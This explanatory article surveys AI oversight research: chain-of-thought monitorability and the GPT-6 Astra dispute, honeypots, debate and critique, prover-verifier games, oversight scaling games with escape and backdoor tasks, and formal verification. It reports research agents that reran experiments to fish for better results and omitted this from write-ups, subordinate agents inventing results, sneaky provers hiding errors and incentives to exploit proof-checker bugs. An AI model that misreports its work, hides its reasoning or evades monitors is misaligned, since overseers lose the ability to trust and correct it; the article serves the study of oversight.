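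The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning would replace written reasoning. They also disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions is enough to prevent harm, which would matter much more if written reasoning were replaced. Some safeguards work without access to the reasoning, for example by blocking a suspicious action, reversing it, or making the model try again. People who expect these safeguards to work can accept a model whose reasoning is harder to read, while those who doubt them need strong evidence before release that the model will behave well.

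The experts also disagreed about that evidence. Developers set up "honeypots", controlled scenarios that give a badly aligned model an opportunity to misbehave. Good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence if the model recognises the scenario as a test. Training models to be honest about what they did and why could also provide evidence, but the experts disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over from training to real use. Many of them thought such training could become central to oversight with enough effort, but most methods were at an early stage. Taylor and colleagues therefore think developers should preserve the channels that already work while they develop replacements.

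Separately from the report, Taylor personally rated oversight at the time as "not great, not terrible" and suggested that researchers might be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what lay ahead.

### Evidence from training

Some kinds of training make written reasoning more useful. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, three Harvard researchers trained two small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. They inserted hints into test questions and had another model, the monitor, judge from the reasoning whether a hint had affected the answer. They calculated the score by multiplying the share of affected cases the monitor caught by the share of unaffected cases it cleared. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 75% would score 0.60, while one that flagged every case would score 0.

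Averaged over the two models, scores rose early in training and then mostly levelled off:

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Computer code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it records the best score at any point in the first 300 steps, and a score that fluctuates will sometimes exceed its starting value by chance. But the choice of data clearly mattered. When the researchers gave models trained on the other three subjects 600 steps of practice at following instructions, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller one.

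The gains had more to do with usefulness than with faithfulness. After training, the models gave more predictable responses and attended more to the question, but their answers didn't depend more strongly on the written reasoning. Monitorability was also consistently lower on harder test problems, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to supervise models on work that people find difficult.

Studies of more advanced models suggest the opposite. In the 2026 OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues concluded that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as developers scale up towards more intelligent systems. The decline that Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2026 from UK AISI's pre-release tests fits that conclusion.

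The two sets of findings are compatible. The Harvard team trained fixed models for a few hundred steps, so its results show how reinforcement learning can change a given model. Each new generation of advanced models also benefits from better pretraining, which can increase how much a model does without writing out its reasoning. A developer could therefore gain some monitorability from well-chosen training data and then lose more than that with the next generation.

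### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, which was due for release that week. Hashim notes that the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to have crossed "one of the few redlines" in the industry. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, said it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

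Greenblatt was most concerned about what might come next. He understood from the report that Astra used only limited recurrence and still relied on written reasoning, though less than before. But once a company has built a looped model, adding more loops is an obvious way to improve it. He thought his own investigation would have been far harder if the agents had reasoned without text. Several experts in Kahn's article feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

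Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said he wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable AI "kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. Some critics were relieved. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had first called the news very bad, but now thought the design increased hidden reasoning only slightly. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to help set an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

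Pachocki's figure means that depth can explain only part of the problem. If a model is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, a task that required GPT-4 to write 49 tokens would still require the newer model to write about 24. But depth only sets an upper limit on what a pass can achieve, and a better-trained model of the same depth may come closer to that limit. Astra could therefore have a fairly conventional depth and still need much less writing than its predecessors.

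When OpenAI released Astra, it confirmed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, OpenAI's technical description of the model, as reporting a "substantial decrease". This is partly because Astra writes less, which gives a monitor less to read. But the card also reports lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, for most output lengths, so brevity can't be the whole explanation.

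OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model's behaviour to be better. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that these two findings aren't independent, because some of OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its reasoning. If the reasoning reveals less than it used to, a clean record is weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

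Tomek Korbak, the lead author of the 2025 position paper, had since joined OpenAI. He attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the new architecture or to any grading of the reasoning. Part of his evidence was that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its notes than earlier models had. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported that models had little such control. Astra's control had also increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with previous models. Korbak found that, across several generations of models, this control correlated strongly with the ability to solve problems without writing.

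Pachocki agreed that better pretraining had made models much smarter without written reasoning and that models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning. He added that models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning ungraded. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

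Mowshowitz accepted that capability explained much of the decline but thought the decline was too large for that to be the only cause. He would have expected a model of Astra's general ability to solve problems at the 5- to 9-minute level without written working, but UK AISI's estimate at release was about 30 minutes. He also asked why control over the reasoning had started to rise during reinforcement learning when OpenAI's earlier work had found the opposite. Besides recurrent depth, he suggested that OpenAI might have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, or that the training data might now include many discussions of how companies monitor it.

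His argument from the trend is suggestive, but it depends heavily on one result. UK AISI had limited time to run the test and warned that its estimate might be too high if Astra had seen similar problems in training. Korbak's correlation is also inconclusive, because a change in design could have improved both Astra's general ability and its ability to reason without writing. Wang and colleagues later confirmed that some architectural changes improve reasoning without writing. To separate the causes, OpenAI would need to compare versions of the model that differ in only one respect. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the company has not published the design.

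If a particular design choice or training mistake caused the decline, OpenAI could reverse it and perhaps lose only a little performance. If intelligence itself was the cause, any company that built an equally capable model by similar methods would have the same problem. That would support the frontier claim for written reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore regards OpenAI's explanation as the worst case and thinks everyone, including OpenAI, should hope it is wrong.

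Both sides wanted companies to agree on limits. Korbak said that the day a leading company trained an advanced model with unmonitorable reasoning would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", and called for a joint commitment to prevent it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might turn down a change that would slightly increase capability if it made the reasoning much harder to read. A large gain would be harder to turn down, and Mowshowitz doubts that companies would keep depth low if greater depth worked better. OpenAI promised in Astra's system card that it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models were aligned. But the company did not explain how it would define that limit, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

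## Checking work that the checker could not have done

If written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on checking the finished work. For some tasks, people can recognise a good answer even if they could never have found it themselves. If they could do this for every task, checking the finished work would be enough.

### When checking is easier than doing

A completed Sudoku grid must contain every digit from 1 to 9 in each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Anyone can check a solution by looking over these 27 groups and comparing the grid with the printed clues, whereas solving the puzzle may take an hour of false starts. Factors are also easier to check than to find. Confirming the earlier example, that 8,633 is 89 times 97, takes one multiplication, but someone looking for a factor by trying the prime numbers in order succeeds only on the 24th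 attempt.

Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. It consists of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If the question is whether a Sudoku of any given size has a solution, the certificate is the filled-in grid. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares its training method to learning a way of checking NP problems. The paper also notes that many methods for overseeing strong AI systems share the central hypothesis that telling good answers from bad ones is easier than producing good ones.

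The analogy with NP holds only when there is an exact rule for what counts as correct and the evidence is short enough to check. A research plan meets neither condition. Its quality depends on results that nobody has yet, and the surest way to check it is to do the research. A reader can check part of a long legal argument by looking up every case it cites, but even if every citation is accurate, the argument may fail because of a precedent it leaves out.

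Even within NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have short certificates. A filled-in grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no equally short proof that a puzzle has none. Similarly, in the contract search described earlier, a single clause limiting liability would refute the agent's report that there is none, but confirming the report requires reading everything.

Experts often disagree even about finished research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2014 and 2021. Each had two committees review the same papers separately. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and the second would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. An AI system that learned to satisfy such reviewers might learn what they like rather than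 how to do good research.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger system, usually with help from other AI. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. Suppose one model argues that no contract in an archive limits liability, and its opponent quotes a clause that does. The judge can then read that clause instead of the whole archive. But if the opponent finds no such clause, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the opponent missed it.

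Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

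Those results may overstate the benefits of debate. In many of the experiments, only the debaters could see the passage that contained the answer, so debate may have helped mainly by getting them to quote it. Debate's advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not have chosen also makes consultancy look worse than it would in ordinary use.

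*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. For each of 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic then said whether it agreed and why. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic.

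They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each type of answer, correct or incorrect, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of those answers that the judge identified and the share of the judge's labels of that type that were right. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
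| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The Gemini result is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to check work they could not have done. The judge solved only 12.5% of the puzzles on its own, while the stronger model solved 62.5%, yet the judge still evaluated answers better with a critic. In the three successful pairs, judges improved mostly by approving fewer wrong answers. The critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

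In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked the solution far less often after seeing a critic's comments, which they treated as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising right answers and whether the judge checks what the critic says. With only five pairs, they can't separate the effects of these conditions from those of general differences in ability. They also used only tasks whose answers a program could check, so they don't know whether the method would work on creative writing or experimental design.

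The effect of debate also depends on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge to assess. Debate helped human judges correct their prior beliefs, but its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. Developers who use a small model as a cheap substitute for a human judge could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether debate works.

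Collaboration may work better than adversarial debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a collaborative procedure for resolving disagreements beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions with weaker AI judges. Both formats still depend on the stronger models to bring out the facts the judge needs. If two debaters colluded, the judge might never hear the decisive objection.

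### One critique instead of a debate

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges did just as well. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, which takes less work to produce and less time to read than a full exchange.

AI-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the AI critics sometimes invented problems. In a hypothetical batch of 100 programs, 10 are faulty. An AI critic flags 8 of these and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 sound programs. A reviewer who examines only the flagged programs reads 26 instead of 100 but misses 2 faulty ones. The reviewer must also be able to tell the 8 real faults from the 18 invented ones. If the reviewer accepts every criticism, the team will waste time repairing sound programs and may break some of them.

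Larger models are better critics, but earlier research also found that their own work is harder to criticise.

### Disagreement between models

An even cheaper check skips the critique and measures how much one model's answer surprises another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, developed this method to catch confident errors, which a model's own uncertainty can't reveal. One model answers a question. A second model, the verifier, reads the answer once, and the researchers record the probability *p* it gave to each of the answer's *T* tokens:

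surprise = exp(−(1/*T*) × sum of log *p*)

If the verifier gives every token a probability of 0.5, the surprise is 2. If it gives every token 0.01, the surprise is 100, which suggests that someone should look at the answer. People can use this measure without knowing the right answer in advance.

The tests covered seven small models, none with more than 8 billion weights. The method's score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer causes more surprise than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the method scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty.

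A stronger verifier helped on some tasks but not on others. The authors measured how far the verifier's lead in accuracy over the answering model went together with better error detection:

| Benchmark | Correlation between the verifier's lead and error detection | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | +0.12 | Yes |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | +0.63 | Unlikely (p = 0.03) |
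| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.22 | Yes |

Gorbett and Jana think models from different families make different mistakes on exam questions, so a verifier of similar ability can still notice an error. But on trivia, the verifier needs to know facts that the answering model doesn't, and models that share a gap in knowledge will agree on a wrong answer. In one pair with almost equal accuracy on TriviaQA, the method scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

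On the mathematics problems, the surprise score was a quicker check than redoing the work, but much less reliable. It scored only 0.62, while having the verifier solve each problem itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.90. An overseer who couldn't have done the work doesn't have the option of redoing it. The study didn't test verifiers weaker than the model they were checking, so it doesn't show how well the surprise score would work for supervising a more capable system.

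### Training a model to be checkable

Debate and critique add a checker after a model has produced its work, but developers can also train the model to produce work that is easier to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) tested this on school mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had on the original model's solutions.

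The team then trained the model through a game between a strong prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which in the main experiments had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining computation. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect ones that do.

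The next verifier then trains on the tricks that fooled the last one. Ideally, this would end with a pair of models that is complete and sound. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, however hard a prover tries to disguise it. Neural networks can only approximate these properties.

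One of OpenAI's examples shows how the tricks changed. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover set up the problem correctly but calculated 5 times 9 as 36. By the third round, a reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error, because the prover made no arithmetic mistakes but multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made the father 75.

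As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although they took no part in the training. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and its solutions were just as easy to judge. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as that of the model trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

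The tax is a measured example of the frontier claim, since the developer gave up capability to get work that people could check. But it may have resulted from asking one model to do two jobs. Kim and Lee split the jobs between two models. They trained a solver only to find right answers, then trained a translator to rewrite each solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. In their tests on a similar set of problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, and a single model trained in roughly the older way got 22.3% right.

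If that result holds for stronger models, developers could avoid most of the loss in accuracy, though they would have to train and run a second model. But Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that their single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may partly explain its poor result.

Like the second-hand explanations that Rudin criticised, a translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. This matters less when the aim is to check the answer, because if every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is true however the solver found it. For the same reason, a reader cannot tell from a valid proof whether the solver can be trusted on the next problem.

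Both experiments used known answers to train the models. Developers could collect such answers for school mathematics, but the hardest cases for oversight are those where nobody has them. Training on problems with known answers might teach habits that carry over to open-ended work, such as setting out each step, but neither experiment tested this. The size of the verifier also mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

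### How the odds change as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how fast oversight fails as the supervised system pulls ahead. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. From the results of many matches, they gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are *G* and *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

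P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal. If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, the researchers used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until the model is able enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when more ability no longer helps. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis. If it is steeper for Guards, oversight gets easier when both sides gain the same amount of general ability.

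The team also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Adding steps narrows the ability gap at each one, but every step has to succeed. For example, a game might give a Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, with skill rising point for point with general ability. If the target is 400 points more able than the first Guard, the gap cancels the advantage and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the Guard keeps a 200-point advantage at each, so each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 52%.

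The study's estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game, were:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

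At this gap, the model predicts that debate gives the judge almost no help. Debate appears to do far better than the other games, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. The more hopeful finding for debate is that more capable AI models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than defenders did because weaker models often wrote backdoors that didn't work. When a backdoor did work, a stronger model was no more likely than a weaker one to get it past the Guard. The result therefore partly reflects the ability to do harm at all, and is weaker evidence about whether more capable models are harder to check.

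The percentages are too uncertain to use as forecasts. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. They also extrapolated from lines fitted to simple games. Their backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. Still, the estimates show that success in overseeing a slightly stronger model is weak evidence that overseeing a much stronger one will work.

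Companies already use AI to monitor AI, but debate and similar procedures seem to be used mostly in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using such a procedure in production. Its literature review also found nothing on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that automated AI research would produce.

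### Reports of open-ended research

AI research is a hard test for these methods because it mixes work that a program can check with judgements that only an expert can make. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Owen and Bye of Epoch AI, a research group, gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training language models. It compares the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

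Both models' write-ups suggested that they had succeeded. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to look good. Suppose a method has no effect, and its results vary randomly along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true figure on average. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

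The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the statements weren't directly untrue. But the models had left out information that a reader could discover only from the records of the runs or from knowledge of the field. The researchers later tested GPT-6 Astra, which scored higher by partly rebuilding the human technique and didn't mention this either. They recognised the technique because they were using it as the standard, but a less informed reader might have credited Astra with a discovery.

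Kirgis and colleagues looked for people who could judge an agent's research in depth. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of resources, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. He also found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

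The agents had their own AI reviewers, which found many of the same flaws. But the agents' self-reviews mostly gave a "weak reject" where the experts gave a clear one, and listed the fatal problems among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a better idea. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

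Kirgis and colleagues think their results suggest that AI can already judge research better than it can do it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. A test of whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research would have to include good papers as well.

Unlike Epoch AI, the team found no significant attempt to inflate results. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which was instructed to double-check, caught every error. The difference may be due to the tasks, since Epoch AI asked for a better score and the team's agents had to satisfy reviewers. This is only a guess, because one study had two papers and the other had one invention task. The expert reviewers also knew that AI had written the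 papers, and may have preferred their own approach.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a shorter account by members of the team, mentions that they spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs. Few organisations could spend that long on every project they delegate. Most would have to rely on AI reviewers, and would first need evidence that those reviewers can tell good research from bad.

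## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave unchecked

Formal verification, which is possible in mathematics and for some kinds of software, means writing a mathematical proof that something meets a precise specification, then having a small, trusted program check every step. Formal verification is the strongest case against a general trade-off between capability and oversight, because a more capable AI system can write proofs that previously took too much work, and people can rely on those proofs without trusting or understanding the system.

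Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and force the model to try again. He would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

### From specification to proof

Suppose a bank wants to verify a function that moves an amount *t* from an account holding *a* to an account holding *b*. Call the new balances *a′* and *b′*. The work has four steps:

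1. Someone writes the specification in a formal language. The bank wants no money to appear or vanish, so it requires *a′* + *b′* = *a* + *b* for all values of *a*, *b* and *t*.
2. Someone describes the program mathematically. This one sets *a′* = *a* − *t* and *b′* = *b* + *t*. A real program also needs a model of how the processor carries out each instruction.
3. A person or an AI system looks for a proof. Here it takes one line of algebra: (*a* − *t*) + (*b* + *t*) = *a* + *b*.
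4. A proof checker, whose trusted core is called a kernel, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule of logic.

The third step can take experts years, while the fourth is mechanical. The result covers every possible amount, not just those someone tries in a test. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics, which usually takes too many steps for people to check by hand.

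The bank's specification is precise, but it misses most of what the bank wanted. A function satisfies it even if it moves no money or moves money in the wrong direction. The bank could require *a′* = *a* − *t* and *b′* = *b* + *t* instead, but then a customer could "pay" someone −50 and take 50 from that person's account. In each case the proof would be valid. This difference between the formal statement and what people want is the specification gap. *The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel, warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

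### Proofs for 123 libraries

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). It took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. Few projects could put that much labor into verification.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem.

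The libraries had no formal specifications, but they had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned these tests into theorems. Software combined each test with its library into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and added checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. It then generated the theorem that this program never crashes. Claude wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq checked it.

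When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. This made cheating possible, because a program that does nothing never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change.

The project covered 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so random testing would probably have missed them. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 per program. Rocq checks the proofs, so people need to read very little of them.

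The guarantee has clear limits:

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Anything smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Use of the library | The calls that the fuzz test makes | Other calls, or the same calls in another order |
| Property | The program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check | Wrong answers that the test doesn't check for |
| Computer | A mathematical model of RISC-V and Linux running one thread | Multi-threaded programs, or hardware that departs from the model |

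The comparison with seL4 is inexact because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, whereas most of the library proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. Some go further, for example by proving that data survives being compressed and decompressed. The seL4 team also had to invent much of its method. Trustworthy Systems counted about 25 person-years for the whole project, including design and new tools, and estimated that a second attempt would take fewer than 10. Even so, nobody would have attempted 123 libraries at seL4's rate of effort, and a more capable model made it feasible.

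### A valid proof for a faulty library

Lim and colleagues, who specialise in fuzz testing, object that a fuzz test makes a poor specification. Their example is a faulty library that lets a program open a stream of data, read from it in pieces and close it. Each read should stop at the end of the stream, but the library limits it to the stream's total length instead of the length that remains.

The fuzz test reads only once, from the beginning, when the two lengths are the same. Claude could therefore prove that the test never crashes, whatever the input. But if an ordinary program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, the library will read 16 bytes past the end. Such errors can crash a program or expose private data.

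The team found that the tests for 29 libraries called an average of 22.1% of the available functions, and in four libraries less than 1%. The true coverage is lower, because calling a function doesn't mean trying it in every situation. The team then had AI agents write replacement tests that allow any legal sequence of calls, which raised the average to 89.3%. Proofs about the replacements would establish much more about the libraries, but they are much harder to find, because the prover must reason about sequences of any length. The team published the new tests as a challenge for others to prove.

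The test leaves out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries, because each has more than 2,000 functions. A test that covered them would have been too long for people to review properly, and an unreviewed test can't serve as a trusted specification. The amount people can review therefore still limits what AI can verify, but they now review specifications instead of code or proofs.

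Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a team of AI agents, proved security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Machine checking spares people from reading the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof the agents wrote, but they still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. A mistake in those lines could undermine the proof, and the people who read them need to understand both cryptography and formal logic.

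Others have found that specifications now take more effort than proofs. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, a team formalising results from a paper reports spending most of its time revising Claude's definitions until people could read them. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, also think the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Kleppmann's argument holds for the proof itself, since a machine can reject a bad one. But a machine can't detect that the bank forgot about negative payments unless someone has already written down what the bank wants.

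### Errors in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about whole numbers. The disproof was false, but it exploited a bug in the kernel of Lean, the proof checker that most AI-written mathematics uses, and Lean accepted it. Kleppmann had also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker.

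A second, independent checker had accepted it too. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that this checker had an unrelated bug, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. He criticised designs that put too much into the kernel, since a mistake in any part of it could let a false theorem through.

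These bugs matter more when AI writes the proofs. A mathematician who stumbles on a bug will probably report it, but a system rewarded whenever the checker accepts a proof has an incentive to exploit it. AI can also help prevent such bugs. By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision and proved it consistent, which means that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. That guarantee assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the compiler that turns the kernel into a working program could still introduce a bug. The developers therefore also made a version in a second programming language, since the two compilers are unlikely to share the same bug.

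### Knowing that a theorem is true

The AI-written mathematics of November 2026 shows what a checker can and can't make certain. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. OpenAI also proved that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^(9/4) steps and no fewer, which Andreas Maier explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* discusses a third result, which refuted the idea that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

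All three came with proofs in Lean. Anyone can now use the results, for instance by giving up the search for a method that multiplies matrices in about *n*^2.1 steps. But they can't learn from the exponent alone why it isn't 2, the value many researchers had expected. Anyone hoping to adapt the proof of VP ≠ VNP to P ≠ NP also has to understand how the argument works.

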